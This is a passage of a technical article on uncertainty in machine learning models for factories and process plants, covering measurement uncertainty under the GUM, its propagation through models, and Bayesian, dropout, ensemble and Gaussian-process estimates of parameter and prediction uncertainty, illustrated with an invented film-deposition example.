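# Sources of uncertainty in machine learning for cyber-physical production: input signals, model parameters, predictions and performance

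## The four kinds of uncertainty and where they arise in a factory

Factories and process plants use machine learning models to estimate, from sensor readings, things they cannot measure quickly or cheaply, such as the thickness of a film on a silicon wafer, the condition of a hydraulic pump or the time left before a bearing fails. These estimates are never exact. Engineers can measure the uncertainty in the input signals, in the model's fitted parameters, in each prediction, and in the model's performance over many predictions. Yong and Brintrup (2021) proposed this four-part division in *Multi Agent System for Machine Learning Under Uncertainty*.

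A cyber-physical production system is a factory or plant in which sensors, software and machines form a loop, so that computed results change the physical process. *Cyber-physical production systems* (Monostori, 2014) describes such a system as a set of autonomous, cooperating units that connect with one another as the situation requires, at every level from a single process up to a logistics network. Connected Everything, a British research network on digital manufacturing, puts more emphasis on the two-way feedback between computation and the physical process.

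### One reading, from gauge to heater

An invented example makes the loop concrete. A chamber deposits a thin film on silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. A model predicts the thickness of the film in nanometres from the chamber's temperature T, in degrees Celsius, and its pressure P, in pascals:

thickness = 100 + 2(T − 400) + 5(P − 10)

At 400 °C and 10 Pa the model predicts a thickness of 100 nm. Each extra degree adds 2 nm and each extra pascal adds 5 nm. The laboratory measures one wafer in 25, and for the other 24 the plant has only the prediction. Real models of this kind take far more inputs. *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (Li, Hsieh and Cheng, 2026) uses production data from 26 to 57 sensors per process, each read once a second.

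A pressure gauge turns a force into a voltage and the voltage into a number of limited resolution. Software then aligns that number with the temperature readings and handles any gaps. Li and colleagues fill a missing value with the same sensor's median over earlier wafers, so a model's input is not always a measured value. The model computes a thickness, and a controller compares it with the target and calculates a new heater setting. The heater changes the chamber, so each prediction affects the conditions in which the next reading is taken. Yong and Brintrup divide this path into three layers (data sources, data analytics and application), though in their description the application layer is a screen that a person reads.

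In many plants, an operator still makes the final decision on a model's recommendations. In November 2026, for example, the chemicals company Evonik described models that recommend settings in this way for plants at Marl and Antwerp, trained on more than a million simulated operating states. Other plants let the algorithm act without an operator's approval. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced with ENEOS Materials that a learning algorithm would permanently control a distillation column, after a field test of almost a year. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), which Yokogawa sponsored, they first spent six months checking the algorithm's proposals and typing in the ones they accepted. The algorithm has since set the valves itself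 for more than four years, within fixed limits and with the older alarms and interlocks still active.

If no person checks the model's output, an error leads directly to a physical change, and the control loop can hide the error. Suppose the film chamber's gauge starts to read 1 Pa too high. The true pressure is still 10 Pa and the film is still 100 nm thick, but the model now predicts 105 nm. A controller aiming at 100 nm lowers the temperature by 2.5 °C. The prediction returns to 100 nm, but the real film is now 95 nm thick. An operator who knows the chamber might ask why the heater suddenly needs turning down. If nobody notices, the fault can continue for up to 24 wafers before one goes to the laboratory, and for longer if the laboratory is slow.

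Errors can also pass from one model to another. In *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe a system that their company, Liveline Technologies, has run in car-parts plants since 2023. One model predicts how the process will behave, and a second model learns to control the process by practising on the first model. The controller can therefore learn the predictive model's errors as if they were true. To limit this risk, the developers train a controller only after its predictive model has passed a test on held-out production runs. They also keep a conventional controller ready to take over, because a model failure there risks physical damage. Controllers that plan several steps ahead have a related problem. The review *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025) notes that uncertainty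 compounds over the planning horizon, and that most of the machine learning models in such controllers return a single number with no indication of how reliable it is.

Knowing how uncertain each prediction is can help a controller. *Gaussian Process Regression for Virtual Metrology-enabled Run-to-Run Control in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Wan and McLoone, 2017) studies a controller that corrects a machine's recipe between production runs. In a case study of wafer polishing, the controller performed better when it took the reliability of each prediction into account than when it treated all predictions alike.

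### What the models estimate

The film model is a soft sensor, a model that estimates a quantity too slow or expensive to measure directly from readings that are always available. Chip makers call this virtual metrology, and they need it because slow and expensive instruments often keep them from measuring every wafer at every step (*Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, 2026). The estimates can be rough. Across six production datasets, the best model that Li and colleagues tested had an average error of between 35% and 69% of the standard deviation of the measured quality. For a bell-shaped distribution, guessing the average every time would give about 80%, so on the hardest dataset the model did modestly better than a constant guess.

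Condition monitoring estimates a machine's present state from readings such as vibration, pressure and temperature. The estimate is often a category, for instance whether a valve is sound or a pump is leaking. Yong and Brintrup tested their system on such a task, using data from a hydraulic rig.

Predictive maintenance estimates when a machine will need attention, so that the plant can service it shortly before it fails. The model may estimate the remaining useful life of a bearing in hours of operation. This estimate is hard to check because the true value is known only when the bearing fails, and a plant that replaces the bearing in time never learns it. For all three uses, the reference measurement is the true or laboratory value against which someone can later check a prediction. How often and how late reference measurements arrive limits what a plant can know about its model.

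### The four-part division

Input-signal uncertainty is doubt about how far a sensor's reading lies from the true value. Yong and Brintrup name noise, drift, resolution and calibration among its causes, and they refer to the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, the framework that national measurement institutes use. The uncertainty estimate can be static, taken from the manufacturer or from calibration data, or dynamic, calculated by software while the sensor is running.

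Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the fitted values inside the model, which in the film formula are 100, 2 and 5. A plant would estimate them from a limited number of measured wafers, and 1.9 and 5.2 might fit those wafers about as well as 2 and 5. Yong and Brintrup say more loosely that parameters can take any value to fit the data. The parameters in their neural network were several hundred thousand connection weights.

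Prediction uncertainty is the spread of values the true outcome may take for a given prediction. If the model predicts 100 nm for a film, the true value might be anywhere from 96 to 104 nm. Yong and Brintrup trace this spread to two sources, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Performance uncertainty is doubt about a model's error rate or average error. Yong and Brintrup relate it to how an engineer splits a dataset. In k-fold validation, the engineer divides the data into k parts and fits the model k times, each time leaving out a different part and testing the model on it. The k scores differ, and their mean and variance show how misleading a single score can be.

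The division comes from measurement science, which helps explain why it follows the path of the data. Met4FoF (Metrology for the Factory of the Future), a European research project, supported Yong and Brintrup's work. It ran from June 2018 to May 2021, according to ERA-LEARN's *Metrology for the Factory of the Future*. The project aimed to account for measurement uncertainty from the calibration of single sensors through to the output of machine learning, according to a closing summary (Met4FoF, 2022). On a test bench for electromechanical cylinders, the project carried uncertainty through every step from raw data to the final classification. On a forging test bench, it had not yet found a combination of sensors and model that predicted well enough.

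The four kinds of uncertainty differ in where they are measured, and they overlap. A noisy pressure gauge makes today's prediction less certain. If the same gauge supplied the data for fitting the model, its noise also made the fitted parameters less certain, which adds to the uncertainty of the prediction. Performance is calculated by comparing many predictions with their reference measurements, so it includes all of this uncertainty as well as the laboratory's own error. Adding the four together would count the same gauge noise several times. A wide spread at one stage does not identify the cause, since an uncertain prediction may come from a bad gauge, too few measured wafers, or real variation in the film.

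Performance uncertainty has a second meaning that matters at least as much in a running plant. Yong and Brintrup mention that a model's performance varies as new data come in, but their definition covers only the differences between held-out subsets of data already collected. After deployment, the error can change and stay changed, which is called performance drift. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the chemicals maker Merck, where predictions followed the measured values closely from July to December but diverged from them between January and May, as errors became larger and more frequent.

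Validation on shuffled data can miss this entirely. Li and colleagues did not put their production lots in time order before splitting them, and they warn that their results may overestimate accuracy on later lots. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains on the earliest wafers and tests on the later ones in sequence, which is closer to conditions in a plant.

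### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the part of prediction uncertainty that comes from noise or variation and would remain even with more data of the same kind. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that comes from lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. If two wafers processed at identical readings differ in film thickness by 3 nm, that difference is aleatoric for the film model. Uncertainty about whether each extra degree adds 1.9 or 2 nm is epistemic.

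The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the plant measures. Yong and Brintrup say that higher measurement precision can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which is usually called irreducible because more data of the same kind does not reduce it. *JUCAL* (2026) makes a similar point about measuring additional features. Suppose gas flow also affects the film. If nobody records it, its effect looks like random scatter, but with a flow meter the model could learn to predict some of that scatter. However, *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates that with another input the same data cover the space of possible conditions more thinly, so epistemic uncertainty goes up while aleatoric uncertainty goes down.

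*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty due to ignorance remains after any amount of data from ordinary operation, yet disappears after a single observation of a different type. In the film chamber, for example, if the plant always raises temperature and pressure together in the same proportion, no number of production wafers will separate their effects. The thickness at a recipe that raises only the temperature stays uncertain until someone runs a trial wafer. Researchers also use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in conflicting ways, as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues at length, so a reported split between the two means little without the definitions behind it.

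### Drift, shift and calibration

Sensor drift is a slow change in a sensor's reading while the measured quantity stays the same, as when the gauge reading gradually rose to 11 Pa in a 10 Pa chamber. An input shift is a change in the range or mix of the inputs while the relation between input and outcome holds. For example, the plant actually moves to 420 °C, and each degree still adds 2 nm. A relation change is a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs. For example, residue builds up on the chamber walls, and each degree now adds only 1.5 nm.

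A real change in the relation between inputs and output can greatly increase a model's error. Li and colleagues cite an etching line that introduced a new product without changing the recipe. Processing time, which had hardly mattered for etch depth, became strongly associated with it, and the existing model's average error rose from 10.03 to 44.34.

Names vary in the literature. Gao and colleagues call an input shift "data drift" and a relation change "concept drift". Choi and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in the inputs, but in their introduction they use "covariate drift" for a change in the relation between sensors and outcome. The events are also hard to tell apart. A drifting gauge looks like an input shift in the recorded pressures alone. Once laboratory values arrive, it looks like a relation change, because the same reading now corresponds to a different thickness.

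Calibration has two senses here. Instrument calibration means comparing a sensor with a known standard and correcting it. Calibrated uncertainty means that the stated uncertainty matches the observed error, so that 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. The share of true values that fall inside the intervals is called the coverage. If the laboratory measures 200 wafers, about 190 of the measured values should fall inside their 95% intervals. The film plant measures one wafer in 25, so it would have to process 5,000 wafers to collect those 200 measurements.

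A plant can have either kind of calibration without the other. If the pressure gauge had read 1 Pa too high from the start, including while engineers collected the data for fitting, the fitted model would have compensated for the offset, and its predictions and intervals could be sound. A technician then calibrates the gauge. At a true 10 Pa it now reads 10 instead of 11, and the model predicts 95 nm for a film that is still 100 nm thick. Correcting the gauge has introduced a 5 nm error, so the plant must refit the model or restore the offset in software before the controller acts on the model's predictions.

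## Theory: how sensor error reaches a model's output

Correcting a gauge against a standard removes most of its error but leaves some doubt, because the standard and the comparison are imperfect. Measurement scientists express that doubt according to the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM). The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a committee of international measurement and standards bodies, published the GUM's main text, *Evaluation of measurement data*, in 2008 as a corrected edition of a 1995 guide. Work on the guide began with a survey in the late 1970s. Almost all of the 21 laboratories that had replied by early 1979 wanted a common procedure, but they did not agree on a method.

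### What a stated uncertainty means

JCGM defines measurement uncertainty as a parameter that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the measured quantity. Error is the difference between a reading and the true value. Nobody knows the error of a particular reading exactly, since that would require knowing the true value. A thermometer with a large uncertainty may still give a reading that is exactly right.

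Standard uncertainty is uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. Suppose the film chamber's thermometer reads 400 °C with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 °C. Multiplying the standard uncertainty by a coverage factor, usually between 2 and 3, gives the expanded uncertainty. With a factor of 2, the expanded uncertainty is 1 °C, and the interval from 399 to 401 °C has about a 95% chance of containing the true temperature if the distribution is bell-shaped. JCGM asks laboratories always to report the factor, since "±1 °C" alone could mean one, two or three standard deviations.

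An engineer can evaluate a standard uncertainty from repeated readings, which JCGM calls a Type A evaluation. In JCGM's example, 20 temperature readings average about 100.1 °C and have a standard deviation of 1.49 °C. A single reading then has a standard uncertainty of about 1.5 °C, and the average of all 20 has a standard uncertainty of 1.49/√20, or 0.33 °C. The estimated standard deviation is itself uncertain, by about 24% with ten readings and 10% with 50.

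A Type B evaluation uses knowledge other than repeated readings, such as a calibration certificate, a data sheet or experience with similar instruments. If a certificate gives an uncertainty of 240 micrograms at three standard deviations, the standard uncertainty is 80 micrograms. If a data sheet gives only a limit of ±0.2 Pa on a gauge's error, and there is no reason to think any error in that range is more likely than another, the standard uncertainty is 0.2/√3, or about 0.12 Pa. JCGM treats the two types as equally legitimate. The type depends on how the uncertainty is evaluated, not on whether the error is random or fixed, since an engineer might take the size of random noise from a data sheet or measure a fixed offset with repeated readings. An effect that already shows up in the scatter of repeated readings should not be counted again as a separate Type B term.

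### Which errors averaging removes

Random noise differs from one reading to the next, so averaging partly cancels it. The average of n independent readings has the noise of a single reading divided by √n, so 25 readings would reduce the thermometer's noise from 0.5 to 0.1 °C. Readings taken a second apart are often not independent, because the same disturbance affects several in a row. If each reading's noise has a correlation of 0.9 with the noise just before it, averaging 60 readings reduces the noise only about as much as averaging four independent ones. The average then has a noise of 0.26 °C, compared with 0.06 °C if the readings were independent.

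A fixed bias is the same in every reading, so averaging does not reduce it. JCGM recommends correcting any known bias that matters and warns against widening the interval instead. The correction is never perfect, so some uncertainty remains. Drift acts like a fixed bias during one wafer's run but grows over months. If an accurate gauge starts to drift upward by 0.1 Pa a month, its readings over the first year are 0.6 Pa too high on average, but 1.2 Pa too high by the end of the year.

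Limited resolution comes from the step size of the display or the digital converter. A gauge that reads in steps of 0.1 Pa shows 10.0 for any pressure between 9.95 and 10.05, which gives a standard uncertainty of 0.29 times the step, or 0.029 Pa. Averaging does not reduce this uncertainty if the pressure is steady and every reading is 10.0. It can help if noise makes the reading jump between neighbouring steps, because the proportion of readings at each step then depends on the true pressure.

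A delayed reading is correct for an earlier moment. If the chamber heats at 0.2 °C per second and the thermometer lags by five seconds, it reads 1 °C low throughout the heating and is right again once the temperature settles. Averaging adds to the delay, since the mean of the last 60 seconds matches the chamber's temperature about half a minute ago.

Sensor failure can be easy to see, as when a broken wire produces an impossible value. A gauge stuck at 10 Pa is harder to notice. Its readings have no scatter, so a Type A evaluation gives an uncertainty of zero even though the gauge no longer measures the pressure.

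A random error can also become fixed. When a technician calibrates a thermometer, the noise in the few comparison readings is random. The resulting correction contains one outcome of that noise and shifts every later reading by the same amount.

### The law of propagation

A model combines several readings, and each contributes to the uncertainty of the output. Under the law of propagation, a reading's contribution is its standard uncertainty multiplied by its sensitivity, which is the change in the output per unit change in that reading. If the errors in the readings are independent, the output's standard uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions.

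In the film formula the sensitivities are 2 nm per degree and 5 nm per pascal. Let the standard uncertainties be 0.5 °C and 0.1 Pa, both due to random noise. Temperature then contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 nm and pressure 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 nm, so that

combined uncertainty = √(1.0² + 0.5²) = √1.25 ≈ 1.12 nm

The larger contribution dominates because the contributions are squared before they are added. A perfect pressure gauge would reduce the total only to 1.0 nm, whereas halving the thermometer's uncertainty would reduce it to 0.71 nm. The 1.12 nm includes only sensor uncertainty, and uncertainty in the fitted values 2 and 5 adds to it.

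A neural network has no short formula for the sensitivities, but JCGM gives a numerical alternative. The engineer runs the model with one input raised by its standard uncertainty, runs it again with that input lowered by the same amount, and takes half the difference between the two outputs. For the 26 to 57 sensors in the production data of Li and colleagues, this would take 52 to 114 runs per prediction.

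If two input errors tend to occur together, the law needs a further term. For inputs with sensitivities c₁ and c₂, standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂, and a correlation r between their errors, it becomes

u² = (c₁u₁)² + (c₂u₂)² + 2r(c₁u₁)(c₂u₂)

For the film, u² = 1.25 + r. If heat in an electronics cabinet pushes both readings up together, with r = 0.5, the combined uncertainty rises to 1.32 nm. It would be 1.5 nm at r = 1, and 0.5 nm at r = −1, where the errors always offset each other.

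JCGM shows the effect with ten 1,000-ohm resistors, all calibrated against one standard with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, they have a total uncertainty of 1 ohm, because the standard's error is the same in all ten. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.32 ohm. A plant model with 57 sensors has 1,596 pairs of sensors whose errors could be correlated. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), which introduces the series of GUM documents, warns that leaving out dependencies without justification can lead to wrong decisions about whether a product meets its specification.

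### An unnoticed bias

If the thermometer reads 1 °C too high without anyone knowing, every prediction rises by 2 nm. The stated uncertainty stays at 1.12 nm, because the calculation uses only the two sensitivities and the two standard uncertainties, and the bias changes none of them. JCGM acknowledges that an unrecognised effect adds to the error but cannot be included in the uncertainty.

The stated 95% interval extends about 2.2 nm either side of the prediction. If sensor error is the only error, the bias means that this interval contains the true thickness only about 57% of the time. Averaging 25 independent readings from each sensor makes the mismatch worse, because the stated standard uncertainty falls to 0.22 nm while the predictions stay 2 nm too high. Almost none of the intervals then contain the true thickness.

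An engineer who suspects a bias can include it in the uncertainty in advance. If the thermometer might be wrong by up to 1 °C in either direction, a Type B evaluation gives the bias a standard uncertainty of 1/√3, or 0.58 °C. Combining this with the noise of 0.5 °C raises the standard uncertainty of the thermometer to 0.76 °C and that of the film to 1.61 nm. The wider interval accounts for the suspected bias but still has the wrong centre, and if the bias is the full 1 °C, it contains the true value about 85% of the time. Averaging does not reduce the uncertainty from the bias.

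### When the model is far from linear

The propagation law replaces the model with a straight line through the current reading. The film formula is already a straight line, so nothing is lost. Suppose instead that the film were thickest at 400 °C and thinner on either side:

thickness = 100 − 2(T − 400)²

At a reading of 400 °C the slope is zero, so the law gives an uncertainty of zero. But if the true temperature is half a degree away in either direction, the film is 99.5 nm thick. The law leaves out this uncertainty because it approximates the curve with a straight line. The extra terms that JCGM offers for curved models would give the right standard deviation here, 0.71 nm. But the estimate would still be 100 nm, and its interval would extend above 100 nm, the maximum thickness in this example.

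The Monte Carlo method avoids the straight-line approximation by running the model many times on plausible inputs. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes the supplement to the GUM that describes the method. The engineer assigns a probability distribution to each input, for instance a bell curve centred on 400 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A computer then repeatedly draws one value from each distribution, runs the model and stores the result. The average of the results is the estimate, and their standard deviation is the standard uncertainty. Sorting the results and cutting off 2.5% at each end gives a 95% interval. For the peaked film, the average is 99.5 nm and the standard deviation is 0.71 nm. The distribution is lopsided, so the shortest 95% interval, about 98.1 to 100 nm, is more useful.

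According to OIML's supplement, a million runs are often enough to get the length of a 95% interval right to one or two significant digits. This takes seconds for a simple model. If each run is slow, as in a detailed physical simulation, the supplement allows 50 or 100 runs. The engineer then calculates only the mean and standard deviation of the results and assumes the output follows a normal distribution. This method is less reliable but still accounts for the model's curvature.

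Monte Carlo can also be used to check the simpler law. If the two agree to the precision the user needs, JCGM regards the law as acceptable for that case. This check matters for learned models because their output can curve sharply between training points. Models built from decision trees predict in steps, so their slope is zero almost everywhere and the law fails on them. The supplement's conditions include a continuous model, so the Monte Carlo interval for a stepped model also needs extra care. Monte Carlo draws only from the distributions that an engineer supplies, so it misses the unnoticed 1 °C bias, as the law does.

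### Static and dynamic uncertainty

A static uncertainty, taken from a certificate or data sheet, can vary with the reading. In one of JCGM's examples, a voltmeter's specification for the second year after calibration is 14 millionths of the reading plus 2 millionths of the measuring range. Such a figure is valid only for a limited time after calibration, so a plant must decide when to recalibrate. Its main weakness is that it depends on the maker's test conditions, which may be milder than those in a hot or vibrating chamber.

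Software can calculate a dynamic uncertainty, for example from the scatter of the last minute's readings or from disagreement with a neighbouring sensor. This uncertainty can rise when a cable works loose. But scatter also rises when the process itself fluctuates, and it falls to zero when the sensor sticks. Using the uncertainty on the calibration certificate as a minimum avoids a value of zero, but a stuck sensor would then have the same uncertainty as a newly calibrated one. Comparison with a neighbouring sensor can reveal both sticking and drift, provided the two sensors do not share the fault.

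A model can use either kind of uncertainty only if it receives it with the reading. *An Architectural Design for Measurement Uncertainty Evaluation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pilar von Pilchau, Gowtham and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving each sensor a digital twin, a software counterpart that combines the raw readings with the sensor's digital calibration certificate and supplies the value, uncertainty, quantity and unit. Later steps such as averaging or filtering calculate the uncertainty of their own results. Data collectors attach time stamps, and the computers synchronise their clocks, so that the software does not combine readings from different moments. The team also wanted to use overlap between sensors to recalibrate some of them in place. The paper describes the design and planned tests at sites of Bosch, Endress+Hauser and a Fraunhofer institute, but contains no results.

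Those four items do not include correlation. Suppose ten thermometers each have independent noise of 0.5 °C and share an uncertainty of 0.3 °C from the reference thermometer used to calibrate them. Their average has an uncertainty of 0.34 °C, but software that receives ten separate uncertainties and assumes independence will calculate 0.18 °C. The network would also have to transmit which part of the uncertainty the sensors share.

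### Mixtures of Gaussian distributions

Darijani, Beyerer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive Description of Uncertainty in Measurement for Representation and Propagation* that the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, is often inadequate in manufacturing. It is the natural distribution to assume when a result consists of only a mean and a standard deviation, but real quantities can have two peaks, long tails or a physical limit, such as a length that cannot be negative. Nonlinear calculations also turn bell curves into other shapes. If each stage of a long process approximates its result as a bell curve again, the errors accumulate.

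They propose storing every uncertain quantity as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, each with its own centre and width. The weights add up to 1. With enough curves, a mixture can approximate any reasonably regular distribution as closely as the user wants.

In the film chamber, suppose the plant learns that one in five gauges from its supplier's last batch reads 1 Pa too high, but does not know whether its own gauge is one of them. At readings of 400 °C and 10 Pa, the film has an 80% chance of being about 100 nm thick and a 20% chance of being about 95 nm, each with the usual spread of 1.12 nm. A mixture of two Gaussians represents this exactly. A single Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation is centred at 99 nm with a spread of 2.3 nm. It puts the chance of a film thicker than 103 nm at 4%, compared with 0.3% for the mixture, and the chance of a film thinner than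 94 nm at 1.5%, compared with 3.7%. A plant that scrapped films thinner than 94 nm would underestimate its losses by more than half if it used the single Gaussian.

Many operations on mixtures need only simple arithmetic. To add two independent lengths, the software adds the centres and the variances of every pair of curves, one from each mixture. Darijani and colleagues check this on two parts joined end to end, each with a six-curve distribution, and the result matches a Monte Carlo simulation. Multiplication has no such formula, so for the area of a metal sheet they run a Monte Carlo simulation and fit a new mixture to its output. Combining two six-curve mixtures produces 36 curves, so a long chain of operations needs a step that merges curves and loses some detail.

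OIML's Monte Carlo supplement already accepts inputs of any shape, so the gain from mixtures is mainly convenience. A two-curve mixture is described by five numbers, while a stored Monte Carlo result may be a list of a million values, so mixtures are easier to pass between machines along with a reading. Users can always convert them back to a mean and a standard deviation. The length and area examples use invented distributions, so they show that the arithmetic works but not how much a real plant would gain. A mixture can also include the faulty batch of gauges only if someone knows that the batch was faulty.

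### What a model learns from noisy inputs

Sensor error also enters earlier, when engineers fit the model. Leave pressure aside and suppose that the true temperature of the training wafers varied around 400 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The thermometer added independent noise of 0.5 °C. The readings then have a variance of 1.25, while the true temperatures, which determine the film, have a variance of only 1. Part of the variation in the readings has no effect on the film, so a straight line fitted to the readings is too flat:

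fitted slope = true slope × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise) = 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6 nm per degree

Statisticians call this attenuation. Training on more wafers does not remove it, because every new reading has the same kind of noise. Random error in the laboratory's thickness values adds scatter around the line but does not flatten it. The line is also not flattened if the recorded temperature is the recipe's setting and the real temperature varies randomly around it. With several related inputs, noise in one can push the coefficients of the others up or down. In more flexible models, input noise rounds off sharp bends and peaks.

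The flattened slope is correct for predicting film thickness from the same thermometer's readings. A reading of 402 °C is probably a little high, because temperatures near 400 °C are more common. At that reading, the true temperature averages 401.6 °C and the film averages 103.2 nm thick, as the model predicts. The slope causes an error when a controller uses it to change the process. To make the film 4 nm thinner, the controller divides 4 by 1.6 and lowers the temperature by 2.5 °C, but the film becomes 5 nm thinner.

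Now suppose the plant installs a noise-free thermometer and keeps the old model. At a true 402 °C the film is 104 nm thick, but the prediction is still 103.2 nm. Predictions are now always too close to the average, but the typical error falls from 0.89 to 0.40 nm because the noise has gone. If the old sensor's error was independent noise, a quieter sensor does not increase a linear model's average squared error. A better sensor makes the model worse when the fit had compensated for a pattern in the old sensor's error. This is why recalibrating the pressure gauge put predictions 5 nm out.

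Errors shared by two sensors can cancel in a model's output. Suppose warming electronics add the same varying error, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, to the chamber thermometer and to a second thermometer on a block at constant temperature. The fitted model gives the chamber reading a slope of +2 nm per degree and the block reading −2, so the shared error cancels. In the propagation law, the errors have correlation r = 1 and the sensitivities have opposite signs. If a technician replaces the block's thermometer with a perfect one, the block reading no longer offsets the chamber thermometer's error, which then adds an uncertainty of 1.0 nm to each prediction.

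Random sensor noise can cause a consistent error, depending on how software summarises the signal. Yong and Brintrup calculate features such as the maximum, minimum and standard deviation from the 60 one-second readings in each machine cycle. If the temperature is steady and the noise is 0.5 °C, the highest of the 60 readings is typically about 1.2 °C above the true temperature. A film model fitted to maximum temperatures would compensate for this offset. If a noise-free thermometer replaced the original, every prediction would fall by about 2.3 nm although nothing in the chamber had changed. Refitting the model on readings from the new sensor removes the error, once the laboratory has measured enough new wafers.

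## Theory: uncertain parameters and uncertain predictions

A model's fitted values would be uncertain even with perfect sensors. Suppose engineers fit the film model's temperature effect to 16 wafers, four at 398 °C, eight at 400 °C and four at 402 °C, and treat the pressure effect of 5 nm per pascal as known. The slope comes out at 2.0 nm per degree. The laboratory's thickness values scatter around the fitted line with a variance of 4.0, which is a standard deviation of 2 nm. The standard regression formula then gives the variance of the line itself:

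variance of the line at temperature T = 4.0 × (1/16 + (T − 400)²/32)

At 400 °C the variance of the line is 0.25 nm², so its standard uncertainty is 0.5 nm. At 404 °C, outside the range of the data, the variance is 2.25 nm² and the standard uncertainty is 1.5 nm, because the effect of an error in the slope grows with distance from the measured temperatures. The slope has a standard uncertainty of 0.35 nm per degree.

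### Bayes' rule for a model's parameters

Bayes' rule replaces a single best estimate with a probability for every possible setting of the parameters. If θ stands for the parameters and D for the data, the rule is

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

The prior, p(θ), describes how plausible each setting was before anyone measured a wafer. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the measured thicknesses if a given setting were correct. The evidence, p(D), is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result, p(θ | D), is the posterior.

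If an identical chamber had a slope of 2.4 with the same uncertainty of 0.35, engineers could use that as the prior. The posterior for the new chamber would then be centred at 2.2, halfway between the prior and the regression result of 2.0 ± 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Without such knowledge, they would choose a very wide prior, and the posterior would be practically the same as the regression result.

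The Bayesian method makes predictions by averaging over the posterior instead of picking one set of parameters. In practice, a computer draws many sets of parameters from the posterior, runs the model with each and pools the results. A straight line has an exact formula, but a neural network doesn't, because calculating the evidence means averaging over every combination of weights. Trying just two values for each of 300 weights would take about 10⁹⁰ runs, and Yong and Brintrup's network had far more weights than that. Practical methods therefore approximate the posterior.

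### Four approximations and their costs

Variational inference approximates the true posterior with a simpler distribution, fitted as closely as possible. Bayes by Backprop, one version of this method, gives every weight a bell curve with its own mean and width. Each training step draws one value per weight, runs the network on some of the data and calculates a loss that adds the prediction error to a measure of how far the bell curves are from the prior. It then adjusts the means and widths to reduce this loss. Weights that strongly affect the error end up with narrow curves, while unimportant weights stay close to the prior.

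Yong and Brintrup used this method to classify the condition of a hydraulic rig, with 50 draws per prediction. They took the most common answer as the prediction and its share of the draws as the certainty, and labelled any prediction below 80% as uncertain. For the rig's cooler, 99.7% of the certain predictions were correct, compared with 63.6% of the uncertain ones.

Bayes by Backprop stores two numbers per weight and needs one run of the network for each set of weights drawn. Its main weakness is that it usually treats the weights as independent. If the data determine the sum of two weights but not their individual values, the errors in the two weights are negatively correlated. At a correlation of −0.9, the method underestimates each weight's standard deviation by more than half.

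Dropout switches off a random share of a network's connections at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on a few of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues this during prediction, so 50 runs give 50 different predictions for the same input. It adds almost no computation to training, but the spread of the predictions depends partly on the dropout rate that the engineer chose. Suppose the film model's temperature term drops out 10% of the time, and the software scales it up the rest of the time to compensate. The predictions at 404 °C then have a spread of 2.7 nm, whether the model was trained on 16 wafers or 16,000. The correct parameter uncertainty is 1.5 nm with 16 wafers and about 0.05 nm with 16,000. The problem is less extreme in a network with many connections.

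An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and their disagreement serves as the estimate of parameter uncertainty. Ensembles are simple to build, but the plant has to train, store and run every member. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* also proves that the disagreement can depend on the training procedure instead of on what the data leave undetermined. In the plant that always raises temperature and pressure together, networks that start from very small weights will divide the effect between the two in nearly the same way, so they will agree about a recipe that raises only the temperature. Networks that start from large random weights will disagree about it, by an amount that depends on the size of those weights. In another of the paper's experiments, training led all the networks towards the same answer, and their disagreement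 fell about a thousandfold while the true uncertainty did not change.

A Gaussian process puts the prior on the curve itself instead of on weights. The engineer chooses a kernel, a function k that gives the covariance between the film's thickness at two conditions, which is usually high for similar conditions. After one wafer measured at condition x₁ with noise variance σ², the remaining variance at another condition x is

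k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)

Suppose the thickness has a standard deviation of 5 nm before any measurement, the correlation between thicknesses at temperatures 4 °C apart is 0.8, and the noise variance is 4 nm². Measuring one wafer at 400 °C reduces the standard deviation of the curve to 1.9 nm at 400 °C and 3.3 nm at 404 °C, but far from 400 °C it stays at 5 nm. With many wafers, the calculation requires solving a matrix equation, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of wafers, so ten times as many take about a thousand times as long. The result also depends on the kernel, and the stated uncertainty is too small if the real curve bends more sharply than the kernel allows.

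### Errors that every sampled model shares

All four methods measure how much plausible models disagree, so they miss an error that all of those models have in common. Suppose that the film's response to temperature is slightly curved:

thickness = 100 + 2(T − 400) − 0.25(T − 400)²

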